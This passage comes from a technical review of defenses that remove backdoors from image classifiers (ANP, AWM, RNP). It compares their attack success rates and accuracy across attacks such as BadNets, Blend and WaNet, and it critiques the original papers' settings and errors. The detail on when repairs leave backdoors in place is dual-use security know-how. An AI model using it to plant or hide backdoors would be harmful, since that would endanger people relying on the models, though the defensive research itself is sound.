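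The accuracy loss from ANP varies around the average. The SIG network lost only 0.24 points, but the BadNets network lost 3.53, with ACC falling from 93.73% to 90.20%. Fine-pruning kept 92.18% on the BadNets network. BadNets has the simplest trigger of the six attacks, so trigger complexity does not predict how much accuracy is lost with ANP.

ANP took 241.5 seconds, about two and a half times as long as fine-tuning (93.8 seconds) and slightly less than mode connectivity repair (286.1 seconds). Fine-pruning took 1,427 seconds, presumably because it measures accuracy repeatedly as it removes neurons. ANP is quick for a min-max method because finding the perturbation takes only one extra gradient computation per iteration.

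### More and fewer clean images

Wu and Wang repeated the comparison with 5,000 and with 50 clean images. These are ANP's results over the same six attacks:

| Clean images | Average ASR (%) | Highest ASR (%) | Average ACC lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.92 | 3.65 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 1.15 | 3.98 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 2.08 | 5.70 | 6.46 |

With less data, ANP mainly loses accuracy and still removes most of the backdoor. With 50 images, there are almost 100 masks per image, and ACC fell to between 85.66% and 89.54%. Wu and Wang report an average ASR of 5.70% for Blend in this setting, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points, although they also write that ASR always stays below 5%. At least one run must have left a substantial part of the Blend backdoor in place.

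The alternatives did much worse than ANP against Blend with 50 images. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning both left the attack success rate above 99.9%, and mode connectivity repair left it at 43.57%. Fine-pruning did keep more accuracy than ANP, losing 3.6 points on average.

With 5,000 images, fine-tuning at the higher rate reached an average ASR of 1.74%, slightly better than ANP's, so ANP's remaining advantage is accuracy. ANP lost half a point of accuracy, while the other methods lost between 5.7 and 8.7 points. ANP's ASR was a little higher on average than with 500 images, perhaps because better data keeps more masks above the cut-off, including a few that belong to the backdoor.

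Several individual entries repeat exactly, so they call for some caution. For example, ANP's result on BadNets is 0.45% with a standard deviation of 0.17 at both 500 and 50 images. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, but the general pattern does not depend on it.

### What the perturbation contributes

To test whether the perturbation is needed, Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 1, which leaves only the clean loss, and retrained the masks on the BadNets network. ASR stayed high throughout training and no mask came close to 0. This is expected, because changing the mask of a neuron that is inactive on clean images does not change the clean loss. With the perturbation, some masks went to 0 and ASR fell during training.

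Surprisingly, pruning the neurons with the smallest masks first made ASR low once about 5% of the neurons were gone, whether or not the masks had been trained with perturbation. Wu and Wang explain that backdoor neurons only need slightly smaller masks than the rest to be pruned first. Without perturbation, however, ACC dropped sharply once more than 5% of the neurons were gone, because useful neurons were mixed in with the backdoor neurons, while ANP's network stayed accurate.

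On this network, the clean loss alone ranked the backdoor neurons low enough for pruning to remove them, and the perturbation mainly helped by keeping useful neurons from ranking low too. It also produced a visible gap between masks near 0 and the rest. This gap matters a lot to a defender, who cannot measure ASR and so has no other sign of when to stop pruning. However, BadNets was the only attack tested, and the neurons behind a backdoor with a less distinctive trigger might not rank so low without the perturbation.

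The masks become useful early in the optimization. After only 20 iterations, which would take about 2.4 seconds at the usual speed, Wu and Wang pruned the 4% of neurons with the smallest masks and got an attack success rate of 6.28% and a clean accuracy of 86.65%. The ranking of neurons was still rough, and the attack success rate rose again when they pruned more than 10%. With 100 iterations it no longer rose, and pruning less than 8% gave results close to those from the full 2,000 iterations.

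Longer training kept ACC higher, but the defender then had to prune about one percentage point more of the neurons to bring ASR down. Wu and Wang suspect that late in training, some neurons unrelated to the backdoor receive small masks because they are sensitive. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran ANP on eleven networks whose training data contained at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor. ANP still lowered their accuracy by 2.49 points on average, which fits Wu and Wang's suspicion.

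### How sensitive the method is to its settings

Wu and Wang conclude that ANP is not sensitive to its settings. They report that it works for $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.6 and $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.7. I accept this conclusion for $\alpha$, but their experiments make it hard to accept for $\varepsilon$.

There is good evidence for the default $\alpha$ of 0.2. On BadNets, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.4, ASR stayed below 4% for every $\alpha$ up to 0.6, and ACC stayed at 90% or more for every $\alpha$ from 0.1 up. Wu and Wang also ran the test on Blend and the clean-label attack, and ASR stayed low on all three attacks until $\alpha$ passed 0.5.

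The range for $\varepsilon$ comes from BadNets on a ResNet-18, with a single perturbation step. The lower end is generous even in this setting, since ASR at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ was 7.45%, well above the 4% that held across the range for $\alpha$. If the budget is too large, the masks do not converge well, ANP prunes useful neurons and ACC drops. Training did not converge at the default of 0.4 on one of the four architectures tested, MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, so the budget had to be lowered to 0.2.

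The number of perturbation steps matters even more. Wu and Wang varied it against Blend at two budgets, with everything else at the defaults:

| Steps | Neurons pruned, ε = 0.1 | ASR (%) | ACC (%) | Neurons pruned, ε = 0.4 | ASR (%) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 65.19 | 93.62 | 233 | 0.46 | 93.44 |
| 2 | 188 | 13.40 | 93.07 | 239 | 1.30 | 94.07 |
| 5 | 235 | 1.06 | 92.95 | 281 | 5.30 | 93.57 |
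| 10 | 259 | 0.90 | 92.72 | 296 | 31.34 | 94.28 |

At the small budget, a single step is too weak to separate backdoor neurons from others, and extra steps fix this. At the large budget, each increase in the number of steps makes the repair worse, until it fails at ten steps, as described earlier. With ten steps, ANP must have kept some backdoor neurons that the single-step version removed. ACC was slightly higher, so many of the neurons it removed instead may have mattered little to ordinary classification.

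At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a better search for the worst perturbation makes the method worse at identifying backdoor neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sensitivity to that perturbation identifies them, and it means the default works partly because its single-step search is crude. A budget of 0.1 with five or ten steps gives nearly the same ASR as the default and behaves as the theory predicts, but it takes 552 or 944 seconds, compared with 242 for the default. Wu and Wang chose the single step with the larger budget to save time.

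These differences matter because a defender can't detect a poor repair from ACC. In the table, the two worst repairs have ACC of 93.62% and 94.28%, both higher than the default's 93.44%. A defender who chose settings by ACC would pick the ten-step version at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and keep a backdoor that works on almost a third of triggered images.

Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings against a known attack instead. The defender plants a BadNets backdoor in a network, finds settings that remove it, and uses them on the suspect network. Their results for $\alpha$ support this, since the same values worked on three attacks. But training a realistic test network takes far more data than the 500 images the defender is assumed to have, and settings may not carry over to a different architecture, as the MobileNet-V2 results showed.

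### Where in the network the neurons are

ANP can prune neurons in any layer, and an experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, suggests that the choice of layer can matter a great deal. Wu and Wang backdoored a small network with 48 neurons in its two convolutional layers and 512 in a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives the whole output of the previous layer. Before repair, ACC was 99.34% and ASR was 99.99%.

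| Layers open to pruning | Neurons pruned | ASR (%) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 of 560 | 0.32 | 99.22 |
| Convolutional only | 2 of 48 | 0.43 | 99.04 |
| Fully connected only | 150 of 512 | 4.42 | 92.48 |

Removing two neurons from the second convolutional layer almost eliminated the backdoor, while removing 150 from the fully connected layer weakened the backdoor less and lowered accuracy by nearly seven points. A network made only of fully connected layers was similarly hard to repair. ANP had to prune 560 of its 2,000 neurons to reduce ASR to 1.93%, and accuracy fell from 98.08% to 93.86%.

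Wu and Wang conjecture that the neurons most closely tied to a simple trigger are in the early layers. The trigger in this experiment was a small square in a corner of the image, which one or two convolutional filters can detect. Later layers combine that signal with many others, so a defender who can prune only those layers has to remove many neurons that the network also uses on clean images. A trigger that covers the whole image or changes from one image to the next may depend on more filters, but the experiment did not test one.

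## Adversarial weight masking with very few clean images

ANP works poorly when the defender has very few clean images or when the network is small. Chai and Chen demonstrated both weaknesses and proposed adversarial weight masking (AWM) to address them. They designed AWM to work even in the one-shot setting, where the defender has one clean image per class (ten in total for CIFAR-10).

### Two failures of neuron pruning

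Chai and Chen put a BadNets backdoor into a ResNet-18, with ships as the target class, and searched for the most harmful neuron perturbation, as ANP does. With enough clean images, the perturbed network predicted "ship" far more often than any other class. With ten images, its predictions spread fairly evenly over the classes, so the perturbation no longer revealed the backdoor. In the one-shot test, ANP left ASR at 32.83% and lowered ACC from 87.83% to 60.35%. By Chai and Chen's way of counting, an ASR of 10% would be normal.

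A likely reason is that the search can adjust 9,620 factors to misclassify only ten images, so it can find changes that cause errors on those particular images without activating the backdoor. With more images, the backdoor becomes one of the few efficient ways to cause errors on all of them. Fifty images were still enough for ANP on this network, giving an ASR of 11.21% and an ACC of 81.09%.

The other failure occurred on a small VGG, a plain convolutional network with six convolutional layers and 448 channels, compared with 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18. Its predictions under perturbation did not favour the target class either, and no pruning threshold gave both a low ASR and a high ACC. More data helped only a little, and even with 5,000 clean images, ANP lowered average ACC over five attacks from 86.14% to 68.16%. Chai and Chen explain that pruning a neuron in a BatchNorm layer removes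 a whole channel, including whatever it contributes to ordinary classification, and a small network has few channels to spare.

### Masks on single weights

AWM makes three changes to ANP. To avoid removing whole channels, it gives every weight its own mask. With $\theta$ for the network's $d$ weights, the objective becomes

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot\theta) + \beta\max_{\delta\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d} L\big((m+\delta)\odot\theta\big)\Big].$$

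Adversarial weight masking keeps ANP's idea but applies both the masks and the perturbations to single weights. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 on a wing edge and a weight of 3 on the attacker's checkerboard. A neuron mask of 0.1 shrinks them to 0.2 and 0.3, which weakens the useful response along with the harmful one. Separate masks of 1 and 0 leave weights of 2 and 0, so the neuron still detects wings.

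AWM also keeps the masks soft, so a weight can stay at, say, 30% of its original size after training. ANP trains masks between 0 and 1 too, but rounds them at the end. With AWM, the defender doesn't have to choose a pruning threshold, and the repaired network is the same one that training optimized.

AWM's fractional mask values may matter less than the fact that it masks individual weights instead of whole neurons. When Chai and Chen plotted the masks from a VGG trained on traffic signs, most of the values lay in the lowest and highest intervals. AWM nearly switched off some weights and left others almost untouched, much as a binary mask would.

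### Searching for a stand-in trigger

The next change moves the perturbation from the weights to the images. AWM looks for a single pattern $\Delta$ that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image:

$$\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1\le\tau} L(x+\Delta;\ m\odot\theta).$$

The $L_1$ norm $\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to the image's colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values. The limit $\tau$ stops the search from painting over the picture. A trigger is also a change that misleads the network on many images, so the worst $\Delta$ may be the trigger or something with a similar effect. Any kind of error counts in the search, because the defender does not know the target class.

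Finally, AWM adds a penalty on the sum of the masks, which pushes down any mask that does not earn its place by lowering the loss. The full objective is

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\Big[\alpha\,L(x;\ m\odot\theta) + \beta\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1\le\tau} L(x+\Delta;\ m\odot\theta) + \gamma\lVert m\rVert_1\Big].$$

Chai and Chen use $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1000$. The clean loss therefore gets nine times the weight of the perturbed loss, whereas ANP's default gives the perturbed loss four times the weight of the clean one. They give $\gamma$ as $10^{-8}$ in one place and $10^{-7}$ in another. Neither value makes the penalty negligible, because a ResNet-18 has about 11 million masks that start at 1. The penalty starts at about 0.11 with $\gamma = 10^{-8}$ and about 1.1 with $\gamma = 10^{-7}$, and the latter is comparable to an ordinary classification loss.

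### The alternating algorithm

All masks start at 1. AWM then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Set $\Delta$ to 0.
2. Take ten gradient steps on $\Delta$ that raise the masked network's loss, each on a fresh batch of clean images.
3. If $\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$ exceeds $\tau$, multiply the whole pattern by $\tau/\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$.
4. Hold $\Delta$ fixed and take ten gradient steps on the masks that lower the full objective. After each step, move any mask that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer limit.

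Step 3 shrinks every part of the pattern by the same factor. If the search produces a pattern with an $L_1$ norm of 4,000 and $\tau$ is 1,000, each change keeps a quarter of its size. The $L_1$ limit therefore does not force $\Delta$ to be a small patch, though $L_1$ limits often do so in other methods. Replacing the $L_1$ limit with a limit on Euclidean length gave similar results.

Restarting $\Delta$ from 0 lets each search respond to the current masks, so once the masks have weakened one trigger, the next search can find another. Chai and Chen tested this on a ShuffleNet V2, a lightweight network, with three triggers that each worked on more than 95% of images. With 500 clean images, AWM reduced their success rates to 9.54%, 8.19% and 13.16%. With ten images, the rates were 13.54%, 10.34% and 16.21%, the last slightly above Chai and Chen's 15% threshold for a successful repair.

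The algorithm as printed has the wrong signs. It subtracts the gradient when it updates $\Delta$, which lowers the loss and so makes the images easier to classify. It adds the gradient when it updates the masks, which raises the objective and so makes the network worse. The published conference version contains the same error. The experiments must have used the opposite signs, since masks trained to raise the clean loss could not have kept the accuracy that Chai and Chen report. The steps above use the signs that the objective requires.

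### Results with one image per class

For the one-shot test on CIFAR-10, Chai and Chen used ten images with random flips and crops. The table gives ACC followed by ASR, both in percent, for a ResNet-18. Trojan-SQ and Trojan-WM are versions of the Trojan attack that use a square and a watermark, respectively, as the trigger. The l0-inv and l2-inv attacks optimize triggers to be hard to see. I-BAU is a min-max defense that also searches for a trigger-like pattern but fine-tunes the network's weights instead of masking them.

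| Attack | No repair | ANP | I-BAU | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.83 / 97.90 | 60.35 / 32.83 | 60.18 / 97.33 | 76.46 / 8.98 |
| Trojan-SQ | 88.27 / 99.61 | 68.32 / 13.88 | 45.38 / 96.27 | 78.26 / 10.68 |
| Trojan-WM | 88.00 / 99.96 | 50.42 / 35.50 | 57.76 / 99.93 | 74.28 / 8.66 |
| l0-inv | 88.23 / 100.0 | 63.42 / 22.46 | 69.26 / 95.81 | 69.94 / 10.18 |
| l2-inv | 88.51 / 99.86 | 67.08 / 76.16 | 63.48 / 89.42 | 76.60 / 10.64 |

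AWM reduced ASR to about 10% on all five attacks, while ANP got below 15% on only one. I-BAU barely affected the backdoors and lost even more accuracy than ANP on average. Since I-BAU searches for a similar pattern, the search alone cannot explain AWM's success. AWM probably also benefits from being limited to weakening existing weights.

With ten images, AWM still reduced ACC by 10 to 18 points, 13 on average. The repaired network misclassifies roughly twice as many clean images as before. That may be acceptable if the alternative is to discard the model, but few users would apply such a repair if they only suspected a backdoor.

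### More images and smaller networks

AWM loses less accuracy when it has more clean images. The next table shows the average ACC over the same five attacks and the number of repairs that brought ASR below 15%. Before repair, average ACC was 88.17% for the ResNet-18 and 86.14% for the small VGG.

| Clean images | ResNet-18, ANP | ResNet-18, AWM | VGG, ANP | VGG, AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 85.94%, 3 of 5 | 86.95%, 5 of 5 | 68.16%, 4 of 5 | 83.04%, 5 of 5 |
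| 500 | 83.50%, 2 of 5 | 85.15%, 5 of 5 | 66.90%, 3 of 5 | 79.31%, 4 of 5 |
| 200 | 83.07%, 2 of 5 | 84.50%, 4 of 5 | 63.37%, 3 of 5 | 78.09%, 3 of 5 |
| 100 | 79.37%, 2 of 5 | 83.37%, 5 of 5 | 49.55%, 2 of 5 | 75.14%, 4 of 5 |
| 50 | 72.63%, 4 of 5 | 78.93%, 4 of 5 | 47.91%, 3 of 5 | 73.30%, 4 of 5 |

On the ResNet-18 with 500 images, AWM and ANP differ by less than two points of ACC, but ANP failed on three attacks. Two failures were clear, with ASR above 30%, while the third missed the limit by less than 0.1 points. On the VGG, AWM keeps at least 12 points more accuracy than ANP at every size, which is consistent with pruning whole channels being the problem.

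AWM performed worst against l0-inv. With 50 images, it left ASR at 25.73% on the ResNet-18 and 45.36% on the VGG. In the one-shot setting, which uses ten images, ASR on the ResNet-18 was only 10.18%. But AWM also lost almost eight more points of ACC than it did with 50 images, so the lower ASR may partly reflect a more damaged network.

Chai and Chen also ran the one-shot test on ShuffleNet V2 and on MobileNet V2, another lightweight network, with four further attacks:

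| Attack | ShuffleNet, none | ShuffleNet, ANP | ShuffleNet, AWM | MobileNet, none | MobileNet, ANP | MobileNet, AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 84.37 / 99.93 | 44.15 / 32.51 | 69.75 / 2.69 | 88.83 / 99.78 | 51.95 / 85.33 | 67.87 / 2.10 |
| Clean-label | 83.41 / 99.78 | 62.47 / 6.53 | 70.33 / 2.19 | 87.70 / 100.0 | 57.65 / 22.09 | 66.68 / 9.70 |
| WaNet | 89.85 / 99.22 | 64.39 / 4.77 | 76.35 / 7.49 | 93.78 / 91.01 | 75.31 / 18.97 | 74.29 / 8.92 |
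| WaNet, all-to-all | 89.57 / 84.25 | 72.58 / 10.03 | 75.81 / 9.73 | 94.08 / 92.72 | 79.28 / 10.33 | 80.97 / 13.38 |

AWM usually kept more accuracy than ANP, but it lost 13 to 21 points, more than it lost on the ResNet-18. The very low ASR on Blend means that the repaired network no longer recognizes most real members of the target class when noise covers the picture, so it is not a sign of an especially good repair.

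The 10% baseline does not apply to the all-to-all results, which makes them look worse. The repaired MobileNet misclassifies about 19% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 2% of images would be assigned to the class the attacker chose. After AWM, 13.38% still were, so part of the backdoor probably survived, unless the warping itself causes many errors of this kind.

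AWM reduced ACC less on traffic signs. With one image for each of the 43 classes, it lowered ACC by 1.7 to 5.4 points in eleven of twelve tests and by 11.3 points in the other, an all-to-all attack on a ResNet-18. Chai and Chen write that it removed all the backdoors, but eight of the twelve repairs left an ASR between 3.67% and 7.18%, above their own limit of $1.5/c$, or 3.5% here. The limit is a little too strict for the two Trojan attacks, because their target class is one of the larger ones in this dataset and even a clean network would assign more than 2.3% of the images to it.

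### Which change does the work

Chai and Chen added the three changes to ANP one at a time. These are averages over the five attacks on the ResNet-18 with ten clean images:

| Version | ACC (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 60.50 | 36.48 |
| Soft masks and perturbations on single weights | 66.78 | 12.41 |
| Soft masks, with the perturbation moved to the images | 75.70 | 11.83 |
| Full AWM, with the penalty on the masks | 75.11 | 9.83 |

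Masking single weights accounts for nearly all of the drop in ASR. Perturbing the images instead of the network then recovers about nine points of accuracy and hardly changes ASR. Chai and Chen introduced image perturbation to deal with the shortage of data because, they argued, perturbing the network no longer indicated which parts were sensitive to the trigger. Their results suggest that perturbing the weights still indicated this with ten images once the masks were fine enough, though it reduced accuracy more than perturbing the images did.

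The effect of the penalty is too small to judge. In this comparison, it lowered ACC on four of the five attacks and raised it by almost ten points on the other. Another experiment in the paper also ran AWM without the penalty, and the same test on BadNets gave an ACC of 80.38% in one experiment and 66.32% in the other. Differences of a few points between one-shot repairs therefore mean little, and the choice of the ten images may matter a great deal.

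On the VGG, against the l2-inv attack, masking individual weights raised ACC from 47.08% to 70.82%. Changing the perturbation then raised it to 78.34%, and adding the penalty raised it to 80.32%.

### Whether AWM still relies on fragile weights

The full method assumes that the most damaging pattern one can add to every image will use the backdoor. It never perturbs a weight, so it does not rely on the finding that backdoored networks collapse under small weight changes.

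The two kinds of perturbation do overlap in the first layer. For a neuron that sees the whole image,

$$\mathbf{w}^\top(x+\Delta)+b = \mathbf{w}^\top x + \big(b+\mathbf{w}^\top\Delta\big),$$

so adding $\Delta$ to every image has the same effect as changing the neuron's bias. In a convolutional layer, the shift also depends on the position in the picture. But a single $\Delta$ determines the shifts for all the neurons in the first layer and cannot change any later layer directly. ANP can adjust every neuron in the network separately, including in combinations that no input could produce. AWM's search is confined to the route an attacker has to use, which may be why its masks do less harm to ordinary classification.

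The assumption doesn't require $\Delta$ to look like the trigger. No fixed pattern can reproduce WaNet's warping, but AWM still reduced WaNet's ASR to below 9% on both lightweight networks. Chai and Chen say that AWM removes non-robust features, which small changes to the input can easily exploit. If so, AWM makes the network resistant to universal patterns in general and removes the backdoor along with other fragile features. This would also explain some of the lost accuracy, because fragile features can still be useful on clean images.

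### Choosing the size of the pattern

The main setting to choose is $\tau$. Chai and Chen varied it from 10 to 3,000 on four attacks and recommend a value between 50 and 1,000 for images of 32 by 32 pixels, scaled in proportion for other sizes. A value above 3,000 imposes almost no limit. For comparison, the real Trojan-WM trigger has an $L_1$ norm of about 115.

As $\tau$ grew, ACC fell steadily, while ASR dropped quickly and then levelled off or rose slightly. A larger limit should in theory never weaken the repair, because it still permits small patterns, but gradient steps tend to produce patterns that are as large as the limit allows and further from the real trigger. Removing the limit reduced average one-shot ACC from 75.11% to 63.58% and doubled ASR to 20.55%.

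The default of 1,000 is at the upper end of the recommended range, and Chai and Chen say that smaller values tend to work better. But a defender should not choose $\tau$ by ACC alone, because ACC is highest at the smallest values, where the backdoor may survive.

### The number of masks and an outside test

With ten images, AWM trains over a million masks per image on a ResNet-18, compared with 481 for ANP. The masks cannot enlarge a weight or change its sign, but AWM is otherwise close to fine-tuning the whole network and has the same risk of overfitting the few available images.

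Most of those masks may be unnecessary. Chai and Chen trained masks on one layer at a time in a small VGG with an all-to-all backdoor, using 100 traffic-sign images. Masking only the first convolutional layer, which has 32 filters, gave an ASR of 3.34% and an ACC of 93.75%, compared with an ASR of 5.38% and an ACC of 95.15% when every layer was masked. Masking only the sixth layer left ASR at 60.19%. This agrees with Wu and Wang's observation that the neurons tied to a simple trigger lie in early layers.

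An independent test casts doubt on how easily other people can reproduce AWM's results. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, compared ten defenses on eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three poisoning rates. Their median ASR for three of the methods was as follows:

| Clean images per class | ANP | AWM | Invertible masks |
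|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.4% | 79.0% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 25.2% | 74.7% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 66.5% | 4.2% |

AWM did much worse than ANP, the method it was meant to improve on. It also caused almost no loss of accuracy, with a median relative loss of at most 0.4%, whereas Chai and Chen's networks lost over ten points in the one-shot test. The masks apparently changed much less in these runs, which suggests that the settings or implementation differed. Dunnett and colleagues describe AWM as masking whole channels, and if their version did so, it lacked the change that contributed most in Chai and Chen's comparison. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AWM will work on a new network without careful tuning.

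### Later stand-ins for the trigger

The invertible masks in the last column come from Dunnett and colleagues, whose method also uses adversarial patterns, but a separate one for each image. They first learn which channels matter for clean classification, then look for changes to each image that mislead both the original network and a version without those channels. The second network lacks much of what it needs for ordinary classification, so the search has to rely more on the backdoor. Finally, they learn masks that make the network assign the altered images to their original classes again.

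This design addresses the main uncertainty about AWM, which is whether the search finds the backdoor or some other weakness. Dunnett and colleagues measured what share of their altered images the model classified as the attacker's target class. In most cases the share was above chance, and the higher it was, the lower the ASR after repair. The method still had AWM's main drawback, a loss of accuracy. The median relative loss was 17.3% with two images per class and 6.5% with 100.

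Other methods use a stand-in for the trigger to compare the network's internal activity with and without it. *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* adds a reconstructed trigger to clean images and uses the resulting difference in internal features to choose which neurons to prune. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) estimate how much a trigger would change each neuron's output by looking for the smallest internal change that alters how the network classifies clean images. They argue that earlier defenses often pick the wrong neurons because those defenses estimate the trigger's effect poorly.

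Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, avoid the search used in ANP and AWM, which they consider too computationally demanding. They train soft neuron masks on blends of two clean images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. For a two-class network and triggers below a certain size, they derive that the loss on these blends is an upper limit on the loss on correctly labelled images with the trigger, so lowering the loss on the blends also limits the loss on the triggered images. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, the method's median ASR was 48.6% with two images per class and 34.5% with 100, which is better than AWM's but still far too high for a reliable repair.

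## Reconstructive neuron pruning by unlearning and recovering

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which damages the network only once, whereas ANP and AWM search for a new perturbation in every round of mask training. RNP first trains the network to misclassify clean images. It then learns a mask that turns down some filters so that the network classifies those images correctly again. Finally, it removes the filters with the lowest mask values from the original network.

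### Unlearning, recovering and pruning

The first step, called unlearning, is ordinary training in reverse. RNP starts from the backdoored network's weights $\theta$ and raises the loss on the defense data $D$:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\ L\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big).$$

Unlearning can change every weight separately, with no perturbation budget. To limit the damage, it stops once accuracy on the defense data falls to about the level of random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes through 500 clean images, and unlearning took between 5 and 15 passes.

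The second step, recovering, freezes the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and learns one mask for each of the $n$ filters:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\ L\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),\,y\big).$$

As in ANP, all masks start at 1 and stay between 0 and 1. This step uses the same 500 images and takes 20 passes.

RNP then discards the damaged weights, restores $\theta$ and removes every filter whose mask is below the pruning threshold. It leaves the other filters unscaled and does no fine-tuning. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that accuracy drops by about two points, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

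*Code for ICML 2023 Paper "Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense"* includes a log of one complete run on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor.

| Stage | ACC (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored network | 93.40 | 100.00 |
| After unlearning | 33.68 | 100.00 |
| After 7 passes of recovering | 70.53 | 47.91 |
| After 20 passes of recovering | 84.02 | 69.88 |
| Original network, 24 neurons pruned | 92.80 | 6.61 |
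| Original network, 32 neurons pruned | 92.77 | 1.72 |

Unlearning in this run took 13 passes and stopped at 20% accuracy on the defense data instead of 10%. ASR stayed at 100% throughout, so unlearning destroyed much of the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs but left the backdoor working.

During recovering, the code also multiplies the loss by a constant that is not in the published objective. BackdoorBench's implementation, *defense.rnp*, also has this setting. Because there is only one loss to minimize, the constant changes the size of the steps but not which masks are best.

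### What a low mask means

Li and colleagues explain the low masks of backdoor neurons by saying that the network "repurposes" these neurons. In their account, unlearning erases clean features and leaves backdoor neurons almost unchanged. Masks are too coarse to restore the erased features fully, so recovering makes the network use the backdoor neurons to compensate, and the masks of those neurons fall towards 0.

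This is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. A mask multiplies a whole filter by a number no greater than 1, so it can weaken the filter's response but can't make it respond to something new. And if a backdoor filter did help replace lost clean features, lowering its mask would raise the loss, so the mask would stay near 1.

A simpler explanation is that a filter gets a low mask when turning it down reduces errors on clean images. After unlearning, the network favours the target class, so the filters that push images towards that class cause many of the errors. This explanation is inferred from the algorithm, and Li and colleagues do not give it.

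Suppose the damaged network gives a picture of a frog a score of 2 for "frog" and 3.5 for "plane", the target class, and that 3 points of the "plane" score come from one backdoor filter that now fires without the trigger. With a mask $m$ on that filter, the "plane" score is

$$0.5 + 3m,$$

and the network answers "frog" once $m$ is below 0.5. A filter that contributes to the "frog" score would ideally get a mask above 1 to make up for the damage, but the upper limit keeps it at 1.

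Several measurements support this explanation. Li and colleagues report that the unlearned network tends to assign all the clean images to the target class. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities*, measured neuron outputs in the last convolutional layer and found that unlearning on clean images mainly raised the neurons' responses to triggered images, while responses to clean images changed only slightly. Unlearning therefore strengthens the backdoor neurons. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) explains that amplifying these neurons is one way to increase the network's error on images that do not belong to the target class.

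Li and colleagues show feature maps of one triggered image in which the response to the trigger almost disappears after recovering. In the logged run, however, the recovered network still had an ASR of 69.88%. This could happen if recovering only has to stop backdoor filters from causing errors on clean images, because the filters could still be strong enough for a real trigger to activate. Pruning then removes these filters completely.

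On this account, RNP relies on the same fragility as ANP. Li and colleagues themselves compare unlearning to an adversarial perturbation of the neurons.

The explanation also implies that the method can wrongly give low masks to filters that have nothing to do with the backdoor. Unlearning damages ordinary filters too, and some of them then cause errors on clean images, so turning them down also lowers the loss.

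### Results on twelve attacks

Li and colleagues compared RNP with ANP on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. Since several ASR values are close to 0, they must have left out images of the target class when measuring ASR. The DFST attack uses a change of image style as its trigger, and the weight-perturbation attack is the one by Garg and Goel described earlier. Each pair of numbers is ASR followed by ACC, in percent.

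| Attack | No repair | ANP | Neurons pruned by ANP | RNP | Neurons pruned by RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 / 93.40 | 0.53 / 91.61 | 94 | 0.20 / 92.22 | 41 |
| Trojan | 99.90 / 93.15 | 1.00 / 92.37 | 96 | 2.23 / 92.56 | 48 |
| Blend | 100.00 / 93.10 | 0.50 / 92.31 | 42 | 0.33 / 92.62 | 28 |
| Clean-label | 100.00 / 94.84 | 15.20 / 92.86 | 135 | 8.87 / 93.12 | 103 |
| SIG | 90.86 / 94.59 | 1.19 / 92.97 | 88 | 0.43 / 94.62 | 73 |
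| Dynamic | 99.97 / 91.36 | 9.20 / 89.66 | 69 | 15.24 / 90.18 | 59 |
| WaNet | 99.10 / 93.67 | 13.14 / 92.64 | 126 | 10.98 / 92.83 | 92 |
| Feature collision | 100.00 / 94.67 | 74.75 / 81.97 | 199 | 1.80 / 90.93 | 155 |
| DFST | 100.00 / 94.52 | 10.80 / 90.66 | 165 | 4.61 / 92.78 | 83 |
| Weight perturbation | 94.39 / 94.30 | 0.67 / 92.64 | 56 | 1.04 / 94.24 | 40 |
| LIRA | 100.00 / 92.71 | 20.25 / 87.78 | 158 | 13.51 / 92.26 | 112 |
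| Adaptive-Blend | 71.86 / 92.16 | 23.71 / 90.16 | 96 | 1.09 / 90.38 | 78 |
| Average | 96.34 / 93.54 | 14.25 / 90.64 | 110 | 5.03 / 92.18 | 76 |

RNP had a lower ASR than ANP on nine of the twelve attacks and a higher ACC on all twelve. Of the other three attacks, ANP's ASR was six points lower on Dynamic, and the two methods differed by about a point or less on Trojan and weight perturbation.

Feature collision accounts for much of the gap between the averages. Without it, average ASR is 8.7% for ANP and 5.3% for RNP. Li and colleagues suspect that ANP's perturbation can't locate the backdoor neurons when the attacker has made triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network.

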